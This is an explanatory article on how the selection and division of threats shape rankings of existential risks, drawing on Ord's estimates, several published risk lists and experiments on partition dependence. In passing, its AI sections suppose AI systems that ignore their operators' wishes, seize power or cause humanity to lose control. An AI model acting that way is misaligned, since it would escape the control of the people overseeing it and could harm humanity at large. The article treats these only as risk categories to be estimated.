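# How the choice of threats affects rankings of existential risks

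## What a ranking of existential risks is and how its list is drawn up

A ranking of existential risks lists threats to humanity's survival or long-term future in order of how likely each one is to cause an existential catastrophe. Typical entries are asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and donors use these rankings to help decide where money and effort should go. Humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and for several of the threats the probabilities rest mainly on argument and judgment. The order depends partly on which threats the assessors thought of, which ones they dropped, and how they divided the rest.

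*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates the start of systematic work on existential risks to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Novelists and scientists had long written about the end of humanity, but mostly about one scenario at a time. Bostrom treated the scenarios as members of a single class, which makes it possible to rank them.

### Existential risk, extinction risk and global catastrophe

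In the 2002 paper Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres call this perhaps the most canonical definition. Extinction is only part of it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, listed four classes:

- human extinction, before humanity has reached technological maturity (roughly, the highest attainable control over nature);
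- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never gets that far, for instance after a collapse with no recovery;
- flawed realization, where humanity gets there in a form that is bad and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, where it gets there in good shape and later loses everything.

An extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

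A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Authors set that share at different levels, so a probability of global catastrophe means little unless the author states the share. Such an event need not be existential. Bostrom's 2002 example was a world war fought with conventional weapons, from which humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far bigger than the gap between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents all later generations. A threat can therefore rank high by expected deaths and low by existential risk.

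Even careful writers use the term "existential risk" loosely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), for example, says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he will use "x-risk" to mean only extinction caused by AI.

### Why the outcome and the time span have to be fixed

Two estimates belong in the same ranking only if they concern the same outcome over the same period. Aird (2020) collected dozens of published estimates in a public database, and they vary in both respects. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more over five centuries, while another author, Wells, put it at 0.3 to 0.4% a year. If the yearly risk *p* stays constant, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. Wells's figure then comes to about 30% a century and Leslie's to about 7%, so Wells's estimate is about four times higher, even though Leslie's original number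 is about a hundred times larger. The astronomer Martin Rees estimated a different outcome, giving present civilization fifty-fifty odds of surviving to the end of this century.

Current estimates of AI risk can also look alike while covering different periods and outcomes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, but his figure covers a century and includes outcomes that leave people alive. Spread evenly, it is about 1% a decade, so Hubinger's estimate is some ten times higher, even though it covers a narrower outcome.

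### Ord's table

Ord's 1 in 10 comes from a table in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. When it appeared, Michael Aird, who compiled the database, knew of no other single set of estimates nearly as comprehensive, as he wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020). Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. These are his estimates for the hundred years to 2120, sorted from highest to lowest ("anthropogenic" means caused by humans):

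| Threat | Chance of existential catastrophe | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
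| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| *Total natural risk* | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| *Total existential risk* | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The separate entries add up to about 19%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6.

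In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked Ord how far to trust these numbers. Ord answered that the table holds his own subjective estimates, which he had deliberately kept apart from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits Earth in an average century, about 1 in 1.5 million, but not whether humanity would survive it. For AI, Ord multiplied a guessed 50% chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity this century by a guessed 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. For nuclear war, he used a 5% chance of a full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential.

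In his estimates, Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so a climate disaster counts in the century when it becomes unavoidable, even if people die of it later. He also assumes that humanity will respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If humanity mostly keeps ignoring them, his total rises from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 3.

### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In Ord's table, the risk from nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, which is one order of magnitude higher than the risk from supervolcanic eruptions (1 in 10,000) and two lower than the risk from AI (1 in 10). The whole table spans eight orders of magnitude, from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a billion. A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude, since 3 times 3 is roughly 10.

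Ord warns in his caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That is enough to change the top of the ranking. If the AI figure were divided by 3 and the figure for engineered pandemics multiplied by 3, they would trade places. Nuclear war and asteroids would keep their order because their estimates are three orders of magnitude apart.

Aird found a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for this subject, and half-jokingly suggested that the true values might differ from the estimates by a factor of 10 to 50. He also noticed that a risk Ord puts at 1 in 10 can easily be a hundred or a thousand times lower, but cannot be a hundred times higher, because no probability exceeds 1.

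### Whether Ord has revised the figures

Ord revisited four of the risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had moved far enough to change them. He judged that climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions path and partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia about to expire. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI, with no clear trend. In a later interview, Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), he called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative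 now" than when he wrote the book, though experts still disagreed about it.

Ord's 2024 talk covered climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which he introduced as "four of the biggest risks". His own table does not quite support that description, because its entries for unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks are 33 and 20 times as large as those for climate change or nuclear war. These two categories have no short name, so they can easily be left out of the discussion.

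### The candidate pool and the published list

Entries like those two form a residual category for everything the list does not name. Ord's "other" entry covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Their combined risk is 1 in 50, so at least one of the five must carry a risk of 1 in 250 or more, which is at least four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Readers of the table cannot tell which one. Aird guessed at dystopias and nanotechnology, and noted that none of the policy recommendations at the back of the book are aimed specifically at any of the five.

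The published list is the set of threats that appear in the final ranking. The candidate pool is larger and contains every threat the assessors considered, including those they dropped after a rough calculation or a word with a colleague. A dismissed threat is one in the pool that they left off the list because they thought it too unlikely. Published rankings seldom show the pool, but in his interview Ord described two threats he considered that have no row of their own in his ranking. The first was a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away and Earth ends up like Venus. He found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it, which largely reassured him, though he remarked that one paper can only settle so much. He then came across a milder version, the moist greenhouse effect, with perhaps 40°C of warming, which scientists had ruled out less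 firmly.

Leaving a natural threat off the list barely changes the total, because humans have survived natural threats for some 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about 2 in a billion. As Ord told Wiblin and Koehler, the argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet, as long as natural risk has not been rising. Human-made threats have no such record, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the unforeseen ones is a judgment.

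Drawing up the list also requires deciding what counts as one threat. Beard and Torres say that risks are usually sorted by their primary cause, such as asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics or machines. They object that this works only where a few simple causal chains lead to disaster. War between great powers is an example of a risk that is hard to sort this way. Ord thinks that removing it would take away something like a tenth of all existential risk this century, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is 17 times his figure for nuclear war, and it would rank fifth if he listed it separately. He does not, because he treats it as something that makes other threats worse.

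AI raises the opposite problem, since one row may hold several threats. Aird distinguished five kinds of AI catastrophe:

- systems that do not even try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try and make a disastrous mistake;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator;
- systems that pursue what people think they value instead of what they really value;
- systems that do harm as a side effect, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

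He could not work out how many of these Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes. If it includes all five in equal parts, listing them separately would give five risks of 1 in 50 each, and engineered pandemics would rank first.

### When the list can change the order

If someone estimates the probability of each threat separately and gets every one right, adding a threat cannot reorder the others. Whether nuclear war ranks above asteroids depends only on their two probabilities, which a third threat doesn't change. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and proposed only in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. So a ranking from 1950 would have lacked asteroids even if all its probabilities were correct. Adding them later would have moved every less likely threat down one place without changing the order of the other threats.

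Adding a threat to the list can lower other entries in two ways. A residual category shrinks when one of its threats gets its own row. And if each row counts only the catastrophe that comes first, the new threat can occur before the others and so reduce their chances. But an independent threat with a 1 in 30 chance would lower any other entry by at most a thirtieth of its value, which is negligible where entries differ by factors of ten.

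Real estimates are neither separate nor correct, and real lists have arbitrary divisions. The list can then affect the ranking by four routes:

- A threat that is missing from the list cannot rank, however probable it is.
- Leaving threats out changes how people judge the ones that remain.
- Splitting an entry moves its parts down the ranking, and merging entries moves the combined entry up, with no change in the world.
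- When someone picks the highest of many noisy estimates, that estimate is probably too high, because an upward error helped to put it on top (statisticians call this the optimizer's curse).

Missing and divided entries distort a ranking even when every probability is right, whereas the other two effects come from errors of judgment or estimation. The optimizer's curse depends more on how many threats were assessed than on how many were published. If an assessor looked at a hundred threats and published ten, the top entry is the highest of a hundred estimates, and readers who see only ten will underestimate how much luck may have gone into it.

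## Published lists: which threats were included, and what changed

Ord's table is one of several lists that set large threats side by side. Five others, from 2008 to 2026, show how much the selection varies:

- Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported what participants at an Oxford conference guessed about the chances of various disasters before 2100.
- The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* came out in February 2015. Its main authors were Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
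- Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed six threats for the US government. They work at RAND, a research organisation.
- The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers emergencies that could directly affect the country.
- The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,302 people in business, academia, government and other fields.

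| List | Who chose the threats | Rule for inclusion | Outcome | Time span | Entries | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Survey organisers | None stated; not meant to cover all the biggest risks | At least 1 million dead, at least 1 billion dead, or extinction | To 2100 | 8 | For extinction: nanotechnology weapons and AI (5% each), all wars (4%) |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | The authors, with two expert workshops | Could end civilisation for good; people can influence it; no other entry covers it | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | None in the rule | 12 | No ranking |
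| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | US Congress | Falls under a 2022 law | Serious global setback to civilisation, or extinction | 30 years | 6 | No ranking |
| UK government, 2026 | Government, with outside experts | Sudden emergency with national impact | Harm to the UK and its interests | 2 years for malicious risks, 5 for others | 95 | Pandemic, loss of drinking water, national power outage (named first, but not numbered) |
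| World Economic Forum, 2026 | The Forum | Would harm a significant share of world GDP, population or natural resources | Average severity on a scale of 1 to 7 | 2 and 10 years | 33 | Over ten years: extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems |

The lists differ in nearly every column. When a threat's rank differs between two lists, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference comes from the choice of other threats and how much from the outcome, the time span, the scoring or the people involved.

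The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and rates its impact "catastrophic". If that chance stays constant, the chance over a century is between 64% and more than 99%. Ord's figure for naturally arising pandemics is 0.01%. Both can be right, because the government uses "catastrophic" to mean many casualties and high economic costs, whereas Ord counts only existential catastrophes.

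Agreement between lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some lists share authors and advisers. Sandberg and Bostrom published the 2008 survey at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong also worked. The Global Challenges Foundation thanks Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord for their help with the 2015 list.

### Rules that keep threats off a list

Pamlin and Armstrong looked for threats of "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They searched the academic literature, compared the results with the priorities of leading organisations, and held two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. The workshops added one entry, global system collapse, and removed none. The other eleven were extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic,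 major asteroid impact, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, bad global governance in the future, and "unknown consequences", a residual category among the emerging risks.

They left threats out for three reasons. Some, such as tsunamis and chemical pollution, were too small. Nothing useful could be done about others, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space). The rest, such as population growth, were already part of another entry. Low probability was not one of the reasons, so a threat's absence from the list does not mean they thought it unlikely. They would have left out gamma-ray bursts however likely these were.

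The twelve entries are in four groups, with current risks first, and are not ranked by probability. IBTimes UK nevertheless reported that extreme climate change and nuclear war were "topping the list".

Congress set the scope of the US assessment in a 2022 law. The resulting study covered six threats: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and collisions with asteroids or comets. Where the study lists AI, the law refers to the "use and development of emerging technologies". Willis and colleagues say in a footnote that they concentrated on AI and synthetic biology, and they put synthetic biology under pandemics. The study therefore left out every other new technology without estimating its probability.

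The UK government assesses each threat by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once assessors have set aside highly unlikely extremes. A ranking of existential risks is concerned with those extremes. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials consult experts inside and outside government to identify the risks, and each department assesses the ones it is responsible for. The public register is the external version of an internal assessment, and it deliberately omits some highly sensitive areas.

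The World Economic Forum asks respondents about 33 risks it selected beforehand. Respondents can name others they think are missing, but the published rankings cover only the 33. The 2008 survey was similar. Several participants suggested adding a totalitarian world government, climate-induced disasters or ecological crises, and others mentioned asteroids or physics experiments. These suggestions came without probabilities, so they could not be ranked.

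### How the question changes the order

Comparisons within one survey are cleaner. In 2008 the same list of eight threats went to the same group of people, with three levels of harm for each threat. These are the median answers:

| Threat | Extinction | At least 1 billion dead | At least 1 million dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 10% |
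| All wars, including civil wars | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% | 5% | 60% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 0.03% | 1% | 15% |

AI ranks joint first for extinction but seventh of eight for a million deaths. Natural pandemics rank seventh for extinction and second for a million deaths. The figure for AI is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, which suggests that many participants expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. They clearly did not expect this of natural pandemics, whose figure is 100 times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths.

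Some of the differences come from wording. The survey asked for the total killed in *all* wars but only in the *single biggest* pandemic, which raises war relative to pandemics at the lower levels of harm. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, but some participants may have meant a blank as zero. If so, the medians are too high, perhaps most of all for threats that many participants considered impossible.

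The World Economic Forum used two different questions to rank risks over three time spans, and AI's rank varied widely. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis. Only 4% picked AI, which put it 8th. For the two years to 2028, they instead scored each risk for severity, and AI came 30th by average score. Scored the same way for the ten years to 2036, it came 5th.

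The Forum suggests that respondents see AI risks as still distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Seeing AI risks as distant can explain the rise from 30th to 5th, but it cannot easily explain why AI ranks higher for the current year than for the next two. The change of question probably accounts for much of that gap, because a small group of very worried people can raise a threat's rank in a count of first choices while barely changing an average.

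### Molecular nanotechnology, AI and climate change

Three threats have had very different histories on these lists:

| List | Molecular nanotechnology | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | Weapons joint 1st, accidents 6th | Joint 1st | Not listed |
| Twelve risks, 2015 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| RAND, 2024 | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| UK register, 2026 | Not among the most significant risks | On a separate list of chronic risks | On a separate list of chronic risks |
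| World Economic Forum, 2026 (ten years) | No entry of its own | 5th | Several entries, one of them 1st |

Molecular nanotechnology means machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. In 2008, participants gave weapons of this kind a 5% chance of causing extinction, five times their figure for nuclear war. Nanotechnology was still one of the Global Challenges Foundation's twelve risks in 2015, and Ord put it in his "other" category in 2020. Later lists don't name it. The Forum's entry for "frontier technologies", which ranked 25th over ten years, gives quantum technology, biotechnology and geoengineering as examples. The foundation's website now presents five of the biggest risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids.

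Neither RAND nor the Forum estimated that a nanotechnology catastrophe had a low probability. Expert doubts about whether such machines are feasible may have contributed to the threat's disappearance from the lists, but Willis and colleagues present their focus on AI and synthetic biology simply as the scope of their study. A reader cannot tell from these lists alone whether the threat became less probable or assessors just stopped asking about it.

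AI has stayed on most of the lists, but the risks counted under it have changed. The 2008 survey covered deaths from superintelligent AI. The RAND study covers computer systems at or near human ability, including how they could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse. The foundation's current entry covers only military decisions. Even if all three groups had given a probability, the numbers would have measured different things.

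Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They found little data or rigorous modelling to estimate it from and, unlike Ord, give no numerical estimate.

The UK register leaves out AI and climate change because the government classes them as chronic risks, which weaken a country over many years. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events. This classification doesn't depend on how serious a risk is. The government assesses chronic risks by a different method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) contains 26 of them. Some effects of climate change still appear in the register, which has entries for heatwaves and three kinds of flooding.

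Members of the public have ranked AI much lower than Ord does. In a 2023 YouGov poll, it came seventh of nine named causes of human extinction. The respondents may well have been less worried about AI than specialists are, but the gap between first and seventh place does not measure that difference, because Ord and YouGov used different lists. AI would have ranked higher, without anyone changing their mind, if YouGov had merged or omitted some of the six causes above it.

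Climate change was only a write-in suggestion in 2008, but by 2026 extreme weather was first in the Forum's ten-year ranking. This doesn't necessarily mean the science became more alarming. Ord thought in 2024 that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Much of the rise comes from the outcome being measured. The Forum counts damage to GDP and natural resources, which climate change can cause long before it threatens human survival. Willis and colleagues say that 2°C of warming is likely, and would be catastrophic locally or regionally but not globally. They put the chance of warming above 4°C, which could be catastrophic, at less than 1%.

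### New evidence and new entries

Comparing successive editions of the same list makes it easier to tell whether a change came from new evidence or from a different choice of threats. In 2026, for example, the UK government raised the impact rating of a threat already on its list, failure of the water supply, to the highest level because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected.

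Defence Online (2026) reported that the same edition also added seven entries. Four involve digital systems: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, and a general digital failure. The other three are interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. For these additions, new evidence is harder to separate from a change in scope. Officials added the general digital failure after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, so a real event prompted that entry. But the number of digital entries added does not measure how much the danger increased.

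The World Economic Forum kept the same 33 risks in its survey as the year before and renamed only one. In the two-year ranking, economic conflict between states rose eight places to first, and critical change to Earth systems fell seven places to 24th. Since the list hardly changed, these moves must reflect different answers, or perhaps different respondents. The survey measures opinion, so the moves don't show that the dangers had changed.

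### Splitting and merging entries

The ranking in the 2008 figures depends on how threats are divided into entries. AI is joint first for extinction, at 5%. If the organisers had split it into three equal parts, such as accidents, deliberate misuse, and AI systems that seize power, each would have had about 1.7%. The three would have taken fourth, fifth and sixth place, behind engineered pandemics at 2%, although the total risk from AI was the same. With an unequal split, one part would need more than 40% of the AI risk to rank above engineered pandemics.

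Merging entries can raise a threat's rank. The survey split nanotechnology into weapons and accidents but listed AI as a single entry. If the two nanotechnology entries don't overlap, they total 5.5%, and a combined entry would have ranked first alone.

Where assessors draw the line can also matter more than the threat's name. Willis and colleagues say that an asteroid about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, hits Earth roughly once a century. One of about 300 metres comes every 100,000 years, and one of about 3 kilometres every 10 million years. Over the 30 years of their study, the chances are about 26%, 0.03% and 0.0003%. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption over the same period is about 0.2%. "Asteroids" would therefore rank above or below "supervolcanoes" depending on the smallest asteroid that counts. (These are chances of the event, not of a global catastrophe.)

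The RAND study has six entries, but it plots thirteen scenarios to compare the quality of the evidence. "Severe pandemics", for instance, includes both natural outbreaks, for which the study found strong evidence of rising risk, and engineered or accidental ones, for which it found little evidence at all. A single number for both would hide that difference.

The effect of splitting a category depends on the scoring system. The UK register sorts likelihoods into bands, most of which span a factor of five. If a category with a 6% chance were split equally into three, each part would have a 2% chance and fall one band lower. If the category had a 21% chance, each part would have a 7% chance and stay in the same band.

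With average severity scores, splitting a category into several entries can give it more places near the top of a ranking. Five of the Forum's six environmental entries are in the top ten of its ten-year ranking, where a single entry called "environmental damage" would have filled one place. Respondents score each entry separately, so a high score for extreme weather doesn't lower the score for biodiversity loss. When respondents pick only one risk, however, similar entries split the vote. The Forum used this method to rank risks for 2026, and extreme weather came third with 8% while critical change to Earth systems came 13th.

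### When categories overlap

Some entries overlap, so the same catastrophe is counted more than once. In the 2008 survey, "all wars" includes "all nuclear wars". The eight medians for extinction add up to 17.6%, or 16.6% without the separate entry for nuclear war. Participants put the total risk at 19%. The 2.4-point difference between 16.6% and 19% is only a rough hint of how much risk they saw in threats the survey did not name, because the medians for individual threats don't have to add up to the median for the total.

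Nanotechnology weapons may overlap with war as well. Participants gave them a 5% chance of causing extinction and gave all wars only 4%. If people would use such weapons only in wars, the estimate for wars should have been at least 5%. Perhaps participants were thinking of terrorists, or different people skipped different questions.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, asked them to assume that a global catastrophe had reduced the world's population by at least 10%. Separate questions asked whether each of several possible causes was responsible. The probabilities added up to about 150%. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the total should not exceed 100%.

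Overlap between causes is a plausible explanation for the 150% total. If an AI system started a nuclear war, forecasters could count it under both AI and nuclear war. If every catastrophe had either one or two of the named causes, half would need to have two for the sum to reach 150%. The forecasters may also have been inconsistent, since they answered each question separately and nothing required their answers to fit together. Dividing every answer by 1.5 would bring the sum to 100% but leave the ranking unchanged, even if overlap had raised some answers far more than others.

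## Experiments on judging from an incomplete list

Comparing published lists can't isolate the effect of leaving out a threat, because the lists also differ in many other ways. Experimenters can isolate it by giving people different versions of the same list. An early study of this kind, from 1978, used a list of reasons a car might fail to start.

### The missing causes

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) studied diagrams that engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the task, in which college students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused. Their answers had to add up to 100. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the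 six, plus "all other problems". The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably did not cover all the possibilities.

These are the average answers, in percent:

| Cause | Full list (93 students) | Short list A (29 students) | Short list B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
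| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *"Other" if it had absorbed the missing causes* | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Short list A left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which had accounted for 39 percentage points on the full list. "Other" should therefore have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose by only 6 points, to about 14%. The rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, whose shares each rose by more than half.

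The named causes stayed in the same order on both short lists, but "other" came third on each when it should have come first.

The experiment shows that the groups contradicted each other, but it cannot show which group was closest to the truth, because it compares students' answers only with other students' answers.

A second study found the same pattern. It also included a question about how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason, and people who had seen a short list thought this less likely. So the battery got a larger share of a smaller total. Slovic and colleagues do not say how far the total fell, but if the shares were like those in the table, it would have had to fall by about 39% to cancel out the battery's gain.

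Slovic and colleagues also tested professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full list gave "other" 6.0%. The 16 who saw short list A gave it 21.5%, but should have given it 44.1% to be consistent with the first group. The researchers called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics gave "other" 41% of the missing causes' share, while the students gave it only 16%. But the groups were small, and "other" again ranked third when it should have ranked first.

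### Why "other" gets too little

One explanation is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and "all other problems" brings few to mind. Another is ambiguity about which branch a problem belongs to. Someone who no longer sees a branch for the starting system might count a corroded cable as a battery problem, in which case the battery's higher share is not a mistake. A third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew up the list to have included the main causes.

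Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three. They varied how credible the cover story was. To isolate availability, they had people come up with causes, and to measure ambiguity, they had people sort causes into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the problem in some cases.

Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that trying to reduce any effect of availability by having people write down further causes before they give numbers can backfire. People who came up with more causes gave "other" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. They found the longer list difficult to produce and seem to have taken this as a sign that few other causes existed.

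People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy it felt to recall causes, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. The more knowledgeable people were also more accurate when causes were missing from the list, though they still underestimated "other". The remedy therefore looks more promising for specialists. A lay panel asked to name ten unlisted threats to humanity might give a lower estimate for "other" than one asked to name two.

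### The pull toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a broader explanation, that people start by dividing the probability equally among the *n* categories in front of them (1/*n* each), then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, an effect called partition dependence.

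*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes one of the tests, in which members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision-making for a living, forecast the society's membership in five years. Each person divided the probability among five ranges. Half of them were given only one range above 1,000 members, and their median probability for a membership above 1,000 was 12%. The other half were given four ranges above 1,000, and their median was 27%.

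Simple arithmetic shows how this could affect a list of threats. Suppose an assessor is asked which threat would be responsible if an existential catastrophe happened, and puts a weight *w* on the equal split:

judged share = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × (1/*n*)

The table uses invented beliefs and a weight of 0.4. The list starts with four categories and grows to eight when someone splits "everything else" into five entries the assessor considers equally likely.

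| Cause | Belief | Judged share, four categories | Judged share, eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Engineered pandemics | 30% | 28% | 23% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| Everything else, in total | 10% | 16% | 31% |

The total for everything else nearly doubles and overtakes engineered pandemics, although the assessor's beliefs are unchanged. Within a single list, the pull narrows the gaps between entries but does not reverse their order, provided the weight is the same for every entry. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to collect expert judgments, describes the same distortion, in which likely categories get too little probability and others get too much.

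People give the equal split more weight when they know less about the subject. In another of Fox and Clemen's studies, business students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. Some saw this outcome as one of four ranges, while others saw it divided into three of the four. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the median estimates were 25% and 75%, an equal split. For the more familiar NASDAQ, they were 25% and 50%. The weight was 1 for Jakarta and about 0.5 for NASDAQ, compared with about 0.25 for the members of the Decision Analysis Society.

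Availability cannot account for all of this. Fox and Clemen asked people to estimate the chance that a business school other than Wharton would next top a well-known ranking. The estimate rose when each of the obvious candidates had a separate category, but not when they were named within a single category.

The equal split cannot explain the whole effect either. On the full list of car problems, "other" and the three causes missing from a short list made up four of seven categories. On the short list, "other" covered all of these and was one of four categories. Even someone who relied entirely on an equal split would have lowered their combined share by only 32 points, from 57% to 25%. The students lowered it by 33 points on list A and 38 on list B, and they weren't splitting equally, since they gave the battery almost four times as much as the engine. Something else must have contributed,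 and availability is the most likely explanation.

Splitting one entry has a similar effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause of car trouble seemed more important when people saw it as two branches. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which business students weighted the features of a job. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group saw it divided into the stability of the firm and personal job security, and gave these 0.20 and 0.24, a total almost half as much again. If the organisers of the 2008 Oxford survey had split AI into three entries, the three might well have totalled more than AI's 5%.

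### A replication with 603 people

In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich showed that wording alone can change how people divide up the possibilities. They asked some students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two outcomes, yes and no, and the median answer was 30%. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. That wording suggests seven outcomes, and the median answer was 15%, close to one in seven.

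Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They registered their methods and criteria for success in advance. The table gives the effect sizes as differences between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations.

| Question | Median, two-outcome wording | Median, many-outcome wording | Effect, 2025 | Effect, 2003 |
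|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one outcome of seven | 24% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.55 (three questions combined) |
| Sports, one outcome of seven | 20% | 15% | 0.15 | as above |
| Business, one outcome of thirty | 10% | 5% | 0.08 | as above |
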